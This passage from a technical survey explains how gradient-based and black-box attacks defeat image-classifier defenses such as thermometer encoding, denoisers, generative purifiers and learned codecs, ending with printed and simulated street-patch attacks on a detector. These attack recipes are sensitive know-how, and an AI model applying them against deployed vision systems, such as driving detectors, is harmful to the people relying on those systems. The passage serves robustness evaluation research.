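For l = 10, a brightness of 0.66 exceeds the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, so the encoding is 1111110000. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so its code has 30,720 bits.

Buckman and colleagues wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and others blame for adversarial examples. The first layer of an ordinary network multiplies a pixel by a weight w, so brightening the pixel by 0.031 always changes the result by 0.031w. Thousands of such small changes can add up to a wrong label. With thermometer encoding, each bit has its own weight, so the layer can respond to brightness with any staircase function. For example, a weight of +2 for bit 6 and −2 for bit 7 makes it respond only to brightness between 0.6 and 0.7.

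A one-hot code, which has a single 1 at the position of the pixel's level, would allow the same staircases but discard the order of the levels. The one-hot code for 0.66 differs in two bits from the code for 0.75 and also from the code for 0.05. With thermometer codes, the difference is one bit for 0.75 and six bits for 0.05.

The encoding also rounds pixel values. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, an attacker can turn on the seventh bit of a pixel at 0.68 or turn off the sixth bit of a pixel at 0.62, but can't change the code of a pixel at 0.65. If brightness values are evenly spread, the attacker can flip a bit in about 56% of pixels. For each of those pixels, only one direction of change in brightness has any effect.

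### The designers' own attack

PGD can't follow a gradient through the thresholds, so Buckman and colleagues designed an attack that searches over the codes directly. They called it logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It works as follows:

1. For each pixel, find the levels within ε of its true brightness. For a pixel at 0.68 these are 0.6–0.7 and 0.7–0.8.
2. Give each of these levels a random score, and rule out all other levels by setting their scores to minus infinity.
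3. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, and average the codes of the allowed levels using these probabilities as weights.
4. Run the network on the averaged codes, backpropagate the loss to the scores, and change the scores in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Repeat, each time lowering the temperature of the softmax (a number that divides the scores), so that the probabilities move toward 0 and 1.
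6. At the end, assign each pixel its highest-scoring level.

Suppose the lower and upper levels for the pixel at 0.68 start with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the averaged code has ones for bits 1 to 6, 0.27 for bit 7 and zeros after that. If the loss rises with bit 7, the attack raises the upper level's score. Once the two scores have swapped, bit 7 is 0.73.

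Until the temperature is very low, LS-PGA measures the loss on inputs with fractional bits, such as 0.27, which the deployed network never receives. This amounts to using a surrogate in the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that approach many times less effective on this encoding than BPDA. The surrogate forward pass is probably one reason LS-PGA turned out to be weak.

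### From ten gradients to one

With BPDA, backpropagation delivers ten gradients, one per bit, and the attacker needs a single gradient for the pixel. A surrogate sₖ for each bit supplies the missing link:

∂L/∂x ≈ s₁′(x) · ∂L/∂τ₁ + … + sₗ′(x) · ∂L/∂τₗ

The closest equivalent to an identity backward pass would be to treat every bit as a copy of the pixel. Every slope is then 1, so the attacker adds up the gradients for all ten bits, including those whose thresholds the pixel can't reach.

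Athalye and colleagues give this surrogate in their paper:

sₖ(x) = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, the continuous relaxation has the values 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. Rounding these values up gives the correct code, 1111110000. The paper states that rounding down recovers the code, but that gives ten zeros because every value is below 1.

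The slope is 1 for every threshold below the pixel and 0 for every threshold above it, so the attacker adds up the gradients of the bits that are already on. A pixel below 0.1 has no bits on, so its gradient is 0 and PGD does not change it, even if it is at 0.08 and could cross the first threshold.

The printed formula may contain a slip. Its upper limit of 1 has no effect, since x − k/l is always less than 1. Both this and the rounding problem disappear if the ramp is as wide as one level and ends at the threshold:

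sₖ(x) = min( max( l·x − k + 1, 0 ), 1 )

At 0.66 this ramp gives six ones, then 0.6, then three zeros, and rounding down recovers the code. The published results may well come from a ramp like this. However, the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defenses, gives the unscaled formula, as printed, as the gradient estimate for its thermometer encoding.

A third possibility is to center the narrow ramp on the threshold, which gives min(max(l·x − k + ½, 0), 1). The table shows which bits contribute to the pixel's gradient under each choice:

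| Surrogate for bit k | Rounding that recovers the code | Bits used at 0.62 | Bits used at 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the pixel | none | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Unscaled ramp, as printed | up | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| One level wide, ending at the threshold | down | 7 | 7 |
| One level wide, centered on the threshold | to nearest | 6 | 7 |
| *Bit that can change at ε = 0.031* | | *6* | *7* |

Only the centered ramp selects the right bit in both cases. The factor l makes its slope ten times steeper, but every pixel gets the same factor, so PGD's sign function removes it.

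The choice of ramp can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose the gradients for bits 1 to 6 are 0.2, −0.1, −0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.1, and the gradient for bit 7 is 0.5. For a pixel at 0.68, the unscaled ramp gives a total of −0.4, so the attack darkens the pixel to 0.649 and no bit changes. Either narrow ramp gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the attack instead brightens the pixel to 0.711, which turns on bit 7 and raises the loss by about 0.5.

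If the gradients of all the bits had the same sign, the surrogates would nearly always agree. But the encoding is meant to let a network treat neighboring levels differently, and the more it succeeds, the more the choice of surrogate should matter. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that a small trained network was a much better surrogate for this encoding than the identity.

### Results on CIFAR-10

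Athalye and colleagues trained networks with the encoding and attacked them on the full test set. The table adds their result for adversarial training without the encoding:

| Network | Attack | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding only | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 50% |
| Encoding only | BPDA | 0.015 | 1% |
| Encoding only | BPDA | 0.031 | 0% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | LS-PGA | 0.031 | 80% |
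| Encoding and adversarial training | BPDA | 0.031 | 30% |
| Adversarial training only | Ordinary gradient attack | 0.031 | about 50% |

Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no measurable protection. With adversarial training, the encoded network was about 20 points less robust than one trained the same way on ordinary pixels. The original comparison showed the opposite because it used LS-PGA on the encoded network and a strong gradient attack on the ordinary one.

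Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% under LS-PGA, so a badly trained copy is unlikely to explain the 30%. In slides for the conference talk, Carlini (2018) adds that they showed their results to the designers of the defenses. Athalye and colleagues did not test the encoding on MNIST, where Buckman and colleagues had claimed a much smaller gain, from 93.20% to 94.30%.

The original evaluation already showed that LS-PGA had missed adversarial examples for at least 13% of the test images, since adversarial examples from another network lowered accuracy to 67%. That network had been adversarially trained, which may have mattered. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) later found that examples made for an undefended network of the same architecture often fooled a network defended by the encoding alone, but very rarely fooled one that also had adversarial training.

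### Training against a weak attack

Adversarial training optimizes a network's weights to keep the loss low under the worst perturbation within the budget. That perturbation is unknown, so training approximates it with an attack, here seven steps of LS-PGA. If LS-PGA finds a perturbation with a loss of 0.5 when another would reach 3, the network learns to handle the first but is not trained on the second. The network can also lower its training loss by becoming harder for LS-PGA to attack, without becoming more robust.

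Training raised accuracy under LS-PGA from 50% to 80%, and accuracy under BPDA from 0% to 30%. It produced some real robustness, but accuracy under BPDA remained 50 points lower than under LS-PGA. Athalye and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained against the weaker attack can't adapt to the stronger one. The network on ordinary pixels had trained against PGD with exact gradients, so a later attack had much less room to lower its accuracy.

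BPDA also misses many adversarial examples on this network, which gradient-free attacks have found, so training the defense against BPDA might not repair it.

### Attacks without gradients

Li and colleagues built a black-box attack that learns where adversarial examples lie within the perturbation budget. It draws 300 samples from a normal distribution with mean μ, maps each to an image within the budget, and runs the defended model on every image. It then shifts μ toward the samples that came closest to fooling the model. It repeats this up to 600 times, for at most 180,000 model runs per image at the standard settings.

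The update for μ multiplies each sample's loss by the random noise that produced the sample, and averages the products. This estimates the slope of the average loss, which is smooth even when the loss itself changes in steps. The REINFORCE estimator for random gates uses the same principle.

They also ran two earlier black-box attacks on the same networks: ZOO, which uses finite differences, and QL, which samples noisy images to estimate a gradient at the current image for a PGD step. The table gives each attack's success rate on images that the network had classified correctly, with ε = 0.031:

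| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box attack | ZOO | QL | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 95.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Encoding only | 92.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Adversarial training only | 87.3% | 46.9% | 16.9% | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Encoding and adversarial training | 88.5% | 76.1% | 0.0% | 42.3% | 91.2% |

With both defenses, NATTACK leaves about 8% of all test images correctly classified (88.5% × 0.088), while adversarial training alone keeps about 45%. The encoding therefore does far more harm than the earlier figure of 30% suggests.

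The white-box column uses BPDA for the encoded networks. The white-box attack comes within one point of NATTACK on adversarial training alone but falls 15 points short on the network with both defenses. Because NATTACK is a black-box attack, a gap this large suggests that BPDA's surrogate left the gradient partly masked. Some of the gap may reflect extra tuning, since Li and colleagues adjusted NATTACK's settings for images it failed on at first, but they did so for every defense.

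ZOO probably fails on both encoded networks because its small changes to pixel brightness rarely cross a threshold. With ten levels and changes of 0.001 in each direction, the estimated slope is zero for about 98% of brightness values.

The QL results are more misleading, because QL succeeded about as often against both defenses together as against adversarial training alone. An evaluator who relied on it would have concluded that the encoding did no harm. Li and colleagues changed QL step by step to find out what limited its success. Its success rate rose from 42.3% to 54.7% when they clipped each sample to the budget before measuring its loss, instead of clipping the image after the step. It rose to 83.3% when they also searched in a transformed space whose values always map back to valid brightness values, and to 90.9% when they also rescaled the losses in each batch to a common mean and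 spread. None of these changes involves the encoding, so a black-box attack can fail because of ordinary details of its optimizer.

In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) attacked the adversarially trained model that Athalye and colleagues released. Their attacker knows nothing about the defense but can see the network's logits. The researchers added random noise of various strengths to the test images, recorded the logits, and trained four ordinary networks to reproduce them. These substitutes are differentiable, so the attacker can follow their gradients, checking each result on the real model.

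The attack fooled the model on all 100 images tested, but it did not keep to the per-pixel budget of 0.031. The perturbations had an average Euclidean size of 2.79, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 gives a Euclidean size of only 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.72. The result confirms that a smooth approximation can guide an attack on the encoding, but it doesn't measure robustness at ε = 0.031.

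### Adding noise before the thresholds

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) proposed a related defense that does not depend on hiding the gradient. The defense adds Gaussian noise to the image, reduces each pixel to one of a few values, and passes the result to any existing classifier. Zhang and Liang proved a lower bound on its accuracy that holds for every attack within a per-pixel budget, including white-box attacks.

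Because of the noise, the attacker can't be certain which side of a threshold a pixel will land on. Suppose the attacker raises a pixel from 0.68 to 0.711, crossing the threshold at 0.7. Without noise, the bit always changes from 0 to 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the probability of a 1 rises only from 42% to 54%. The classifier then receives similar distributions of inputs for the original and attacked pictures, which limits how much its outputs can differ.

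Zhang and Liang measure this similarity with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.03 for the bit in this example. If the noise is independent across pixels, the divergences add up. At 0.03 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the total would exceed 90, and a guarantee based on it would be worthless. A useful guarantee needs a smaller perturbation budget or stronger noise, but stronger noise makes clean images harder to classify.

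## Denoisers, generative purifiers and physical distortions

Rounding, JPEG compression and thermometer encoding follow short formulas, so an attacker can write down a surrogate for each. Other preprocessors search a collection of patches, solve an optimization problem or run a neural network hundreds of times, then return an image that should look almost like the original. Printing an image and photographing the print also gives nearly the same image, but nobody has a formula for the changes. The identity is the easiest surrogate for all of these processes, but it works better for some than for others.

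### Rebuilding the picture

Guo and colleagues trusted two randomized transformations most. Total variance minimization keeps a random subset of the pixels and builds the smoothest image that fits them. Image quilting covers the image with small, similar-looking patches from clean images and hides the seams. Their strongest defenses kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet. Their own white-box attacks failed, which they attributed to the attacker not knowing the random draws.

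The 0% accuracy that Athalye and colleagues reached on the strongest of these defenses came from averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) and using BPDA for the transformation itself. (Their text gives the perturbation as a root-mean-square change of 0.05, but their summary table has 0.005. The smaller figure is probably right, because the text equates it with 1% of the picture's own size, and a typical picture has a root-mean-square brightness near 0.5.)

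They don't name the surrogate, but the identity is plausible for both transformations. Suppose the attacker brightens every pixel by d. The pixels that total variance minimization keeps also brighten by d, and the smoothest picture that fits them is the old one plus d, so the slope is exactly 1. If the attacker instead alternately brightens and darkens neighboring pixels, the smoothing removes most of the pattern. As with JPEG, the identity is accurate for coarse patterns but overestimates the slope for fine ones.

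Quilting is a kind of rounding for whole patches, with the clean patches as its levels. A tiny change to the picture doesn't affect the choice of patches, so the derivative is 0, but a larger change, such as brightening a region, leads to brighter replacements. The attacker can therefore influence the classifier's input even though it contains none of the attacker's pixels. Athalye and colleagues add that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the defender does it.

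Pixel Deflection, from 2018, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, applied BPDA to the replacement step and reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% with ε = 4/255, a smaller budget than the designers had considered. Their targeted attack produced the chosen wrong label for 97% of images. Because the defense is random, they counted a success only if that label appeared in at least nine of ten runs. An image that gave the label 80% of the time would pass this test only 38% of the time, so the successes were not due to chance. They also attacked the designers' own code and trained model, which rules out re-implementation errors like the one that affected the attack on stochastic activation pruning.

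The second defense in their note denoises the image with a deterministic, differentiable neural network. Ordinary PGD through the whole system reduced its accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Its designers had tested it only against attackers who did not know about the denoiser.

### Projecting onto what a generative model can produce

PixelDefend uses a generative model that assigns a probability to each pixel value. It tries to act as the perfect denoiser from the earlier thought experiment by approximating the most probable image within ε of the input through a series of greedy choices. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. It dismissed attacks through the whole system because backpropagating through so many steps takes a lot of computation and makes the gradients vanish.

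BPDA avoids that computation. Athalye and colleagues ran PixelDefend on the forward pass, treated it as the identity on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 9%. The worst-case bound for the identity gives no guarantee here, because PixelDefend may move each pixel by as much as the attacker can. The attack still succeeded, so much of the perturbation, or at least its effect on the classifier, must survive purification. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

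Defense-GAN resisted attack better. It uses a generator G, a network that turns a short vector z into a picture of a digit. To classify x, the defense runs gradient descent from several random starting points to search for the z that makes G(z) as close to x as possible, then classifies G(z) instead. Its designers attacked it by backpropagating through this search. Even with no limit on the perturbation, they fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time, which is a warning sign of broken gradients.

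Athalye and colleagues first asked what would happen if the search were perfect. They looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own pictures by minimizing

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is a penalty that falls as the classifier gets the picture wrong. This needs only one pass through G, so the gradients don't vanish. The attack always succeeded, with an average distortion only 1.46 times what an undefended classifier needs. A perfect projector would return such a picture unchanged, because the closest picture the generator can make is the picture itself.

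The real search is imperfect and often ends at a different z, so the classifier receives a picture slightly different from the adversarial one. Because the attack minimizes distortion, its pictures probably lie just past the classifier's decision boundary, where a small shift can restore the correct label. The attack failed when Athalye and colleagues ran it on the real defense.

They then used BPDA as they had on PixelDefend, and fooled the defense on 45% of the images. The imperfect search also weakens this attack, because changing the input by d does not reliably change the output by d. The remaining 55% accuracy therefore depends partly on the search being imperfect. Improving the search would bring the defense closer to the perfect projector, which the first attack defeats completely.

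### Three ways to get a gradient

An attacker who can't differentiate a preprocessor has three main options:

| Backward pass | Accuracy of the gradient | Cost | Where it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Good if perturbations survive the step on average | Almost none | First test of any step that returns nearly the same picture |
| Differentiable re-implementation | Exact or nearly exact | Programming, plus memory and time for backpropagation | Steps that move pixels, filter strongly or repeat many times |
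| Network trained to imitate the step | Unpredictable, because training matches outputs and not slopes | Training data and a training run for each step | Steps with no usable formula that are far from the identity |

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers for AI agents that read web pages. Its attack computes exact gradients through most of the purifiers' steps and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression.

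The best evidence for re-implementation is the earlier comparison on BaRT's random transformations, where attacks using exact derivatives left about half as much accuracy as attacks using learned imitations. Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the non-differentiable transformations in their own version of the defense with smooth ones, using Shin and Song's codec for JPEG. The same function then runs in the forward and backward passes, so the gradient for each random draw is exact. The attack is a fair test only because the defense also uses these smooth transformations. Against a defense that uses real JPEG, the attacker would still have to run real JPEG in the forward pass.

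They recommend that designers of random defenses use only differentiable transformations, so that others can evaluate the defenses reliably. Exact gradients were available to all of the following attacks, so the differences in their strength come from how each attack used them. The tuned defense that fell to 6.3% accuracy under their own attack kept 85.5% under AutoAttack with EOT. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.1% under AutoAttack, 33.8% under a standard EOT attack and 29.9% under their own attack.

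### Learned compression

A learned image codec compresses a picture with one neural network and reconstructs it with another. Some codecs are trained only to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Others are also trained to make it look realistic, so they invent plausible detail, such as leaf texture on a blurred tree. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put several codecs in front of an ImageNet classifier and compared all three kinds of backward pass.

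Their imitation network avoids two weaknesses of the BaRT imitations. It is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture internally and so can relate pixels that are farther apart, and they trained it on noisy pictures as well as clean ones. With ε = 8/255, the classifier kept this much accuracy:

| Codec | No attack | Codec's own gradient, 10 steps | Identity, 10 steps | Imitation, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
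| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| ELIC | 60.0% | 9.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.5% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 8.6% | 33.6% | 12.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

(For JPEG, the "own gradient" comes from Shin and Song's smooth codec.)

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. Attacking through the codec had no effect, while an attack that ignored the codec reduced accuracy to 27.2%. When Räber and colleagues replaced the codec's gradient with random numbers, they got almost the same result over 400 steps as with the real gradient, so the gradient contained no useful information. An evaluator who trusted the library's gradient would have reported a nearly perfect defense, even though an identity backward pass, which takes one line of code, breaks it.

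For the other five codecs, the real gradient beat the identity by 5 to 27 points. The gap was smallest for JPEG, where the result agrees with Reich's finding that the cubic surrogate beats a constant slope of 1 when an attack has only a few steps.

The imitation network seems to match the real gradient in the table mostly because it had ten times as many steps. With 100 steps, the real gradient reduced CRDR to 8.9% with high realism and 2.4% with low realism, against 26.6% and 12.1% for the imitation. (The 100-step figures come from 5,000 pictures.) The imitation is clearly the worse choice for these codecs.

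The number of steps also matters for the paper's main conclusion, that realistic codecs are inherently hard to attack. After 400 steps, the high-realism version of CRDR kept 6.5% accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 19.2% at ε = 4/255, compared with 1.5% and 7.7% for the low-realism version. Realism seems to help, but most of the robustness at 8/255 disappeared when the attack ran for longer. Räber and colleagues also strengthened a ten-step attack on the high-realism version by taking the gradient from the same codec at a lower realism setting, which reduced accuracy from about 24% to 21.2%. Some masking therefore remains even in a codec with a usable gradient. They also put CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of all eleven, with and without an attack.

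An experiment with repeated JPEG compression shows that an accurate re-implementation can fail. The defense compresses each picture 50 times. Accuracy stayed at 67.9% when the attacker backpropagated through all 50 rounds, but fell to 7.1% when the attacker computed the attack on a single round and tested it on the full defense.

The cubic surrogate for rounding probably explains much of this. Its slope is nearly zero close to whole numbers, and the first round moves every coefficient close to a whole number. If a coefficient starts 0.4 away from a whole number, the slopes in the first three rounds are 0.48, 0.012 and 0.0000002. Their product is about 10⁻⁹, and further rounds soon make it too small to store. The identity has slope 1 in every round, so it would not have this problem.

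Imitation failed on a diffusion purifier. Accuracy on 100 pictures was 68% before an attack with ε = 8/255 and 69% after it. Räber and colleagues suspect that the purifier's output varies too much between runs for a network to imitate. The experiment used about 2,000 GPU hours, mostly to make training pairs. At ε = 64/255, accuracy was 12% under the attack and 27% under random noise. The researchers call these results comparable, but the difference suggests that the imitation learned something, though not enough to be useful at a normal ε.

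### A purifier tested only with the identity

Evaluators now usually attack diffusion purifiers with exact gradients because the identity backward pass misses too many adversarial examples. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) lowered one purifier's accuracy from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% just by backpropagating through a version with fewer denoising steps. Exact gradients used to require too much memory, but *DiffAttack* (2023) and similar methods recompute the purification one segment at a time instead of storing all of it.

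*PurSAMERE* (February 2026) is a purifier whose designers used only the identity backward pass. It fixes its random draws in advance because *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had found that diffusion purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and lose much of their robustness when the attacker knows the draws. PurSAMERE uses 232 optimization steps to search near the input for an image that a denoising network can reconstruct with little error after noise is added.

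The search radius limits how far the purifier can move a picture in Euclidean distance. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the results were:

| Search radius | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under identity attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% | 48.2% |
| 2.5 | 88.5% | 63.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 69.1% |

An attack that uses the whole budget on every pixel moves the picture by 1.74, so even the smallest radius lets the purifier move it farther than the attacker can. A larger radius may remove more of the perturbation, but it may also make the identity a worse approximation. Either effect would raise the measured accuracy, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

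With 200 steps and a radius of 3, accuracy was 67.9% on 1,000 test images, hardly lower than with 20 steps. But the longer attack took much smaller steps, so it could move a pixel by at most 20/255 in total, against 40/255 for the 20-step attack. Even full convergence would show only that more steps with this gradient wouldn't help, not that the gradient pointed in the right direction.

The derivative of a simplified version of the purifier shows what the identity leaves out. Let each step be ordinary gradient descent on the reconstruction error R, with step size η:

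x(k) = x(k−1) − η · ∇R(x(k−1))

The derivative of one step is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. Along a direction in which R is flat, a perturbation passes through unchanged. Along a direction in which ηH equals 0.05, each step shrinks it by 5%, and 232 steps shrink it to less than a hundred-thousandth of its size. The identity treats both directions alike, so the attack uses part of its budget on changes that the purifier erases. (PurSAMERE uses a more elaborate optimizer and also limits how far the picture can move, so its real derivative is more complicated.)

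*TARO* (2026), which proposes another optimization-based purifier, argues that an attack on such a defense has to differentiate through the whole search, including these second derivatives. It also warns that evaluators can easily omit them by mistake, because machine-learning libraries normally treat a gradient computed inside the purifier as a constant. In the simplified purifier, the derivative of every step is then exactly I, so an evaluator could believe they were backpropagating through the purifier when they were using the identity.

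PurSAMERE reports using BPDA because clipping and iterative optimization make the purifier hard to differentiate. However, clipping has a derivative almost everywhere, and recomputing segments during the backward pass would solve the memory problem of differentiating through many iterations. The computation would still be heavy, because each purification needs 232 × 2 × 4 = 1,856 gradient evaluations of the denoising network, and differentiating through them takes several times more computation.

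The comparison with earlier purifiers is also doubtful. PurSAMERE lists three of them with accuracies of 37.7% to 47.7% under an attack it labels BPDA with EOT, and takes these numbers from *ADBM* (2024). But *ADBM* criticizes an earlier attack for not computing the full gradient, so its own numbers very likely come from full-gradient attacks. If so, PurSAMERE was tested against a weaker attack than the purifiers it appears to beat.

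The 67.9% is best read as an upper limit, and it may be far too high. Lee and Kim also tested DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% under BPDA to 0% with direct gradients. A transfer attack would be an easy first check on PurSAMERE. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed adversarial examples through one diffusion purifier with three denoising steps and tried them on eight others, including a simple filter and JPEG. At ε = 4/255, the examples fooled these other systems 80.4% of the time on average, though the attack had no access to them.

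### Printed pictures

An attacker who prints an adversarial picture for a camera to photograph loses control of the exact pixel values, because the printer gets colors slightly wrong and the camera adds its own errors. Earlier researchers simulated random distortions or trained a network to imitate the printer and camera, and they often had to allow large, visible perturbations. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) used the real printer and camera as the forward pass and the identity as the backward pass.

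For each attack step, they printed six ImageNet pictures on one sheet with an office laser printer, photographed the sheet with a phone, and used printed markers to straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures. They then ran the classifier on the cutouts, computed the gradient at the cutouts, and applied it to the digital originals. PGD took 12 steps. They made 113 printouts across all the budgets and controls.

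The classifier recognized five of the six unaltered pictures, both on screen and on paper. Under attack, it recognized this many of the printed ones:

| Attack and budget | Computed digitally, then printed | Computed through the printer and camera |
|---|---|---|
| One step, 4/255 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| One step, 16/255 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| PGD, 2/255 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
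| PGD, 8/255 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| PGD, 16/255 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

On screen, the digital PGD attack fooled the classifier on all six pictures at every budget, but printing undid part of its effect. The physical attack optimized its pictures for paper, so at 4/255 the classifier still recognized three of them on screen.

The direction of the effect is consistent, but the sample is tiny. Only five pictures were classified correctly before the attack and none after it, which is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 45%. The attack also did not average over different photographs, so we can't infer how well one printout would work in other light or from another angle.

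Xu and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that the identity always gives the right sign, because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. A pixel that is already white on paper can't get brighter, and the argument holds only if every pixel of the cutout lines up with the same pixel of the original. They concede that their cropping was not always exact, and offer this as one reason why the physical attack raised the loss less than a digital attack does.

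### Patches in a simulated street

When a camera sees a poster from across a street, the poster appears smaller, at an angle, and somewhere in the middle of a larger picture, so its pixels don't line up with the camera's. With an identity backward pass, the attacker would apply gradients from one part of the scene to unrelated parts of the poster, as in the mirror-flip example. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the identity with a simple differentiable renderer r, which only projects the flat poster into its place in the camera's view. This is BPDA with r as the surrogate, so the forward pass still uses the full renderer, with its lighting, weather and nearby objects. The backward pass accounts for which poster pixel affects which camera pixel and ignores everything else, just as an identity backward pass ignores color errors.

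They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator with a realistic but non-differentiable renderer. The attacker targeted a vehicle and pedestrian detector and controlled one rectangular patch in each of 20 scenes. They measured average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms into one score. A detection counted as correct if the predicted and true boxes shared at least half of their combined area.

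| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Unaltered painting | 43.29% |
| Attack through the full renderer, ε = 2/255 | 33.20% |
| Attack through the full renderer, ε = 4/255 | 17.12% |
| Attack through the full renderer, ε = 8/255 | 4.22% |
| Attack through the full renderer, no limit | 0.00% |
| Attack without the straight-through estimator, no limit | 38.73% |

At ε = 8/255, false detections of background as an object rose from 15 to 110, and missed objects rose from 306 to 436. The last two rows show that the exact forward pass matters here, as it did against PixelDefend. The attack without the straight-through estimator did less damage, even with no limit on changes to the patch, than the full-renderer attack did at ε = 2/255.
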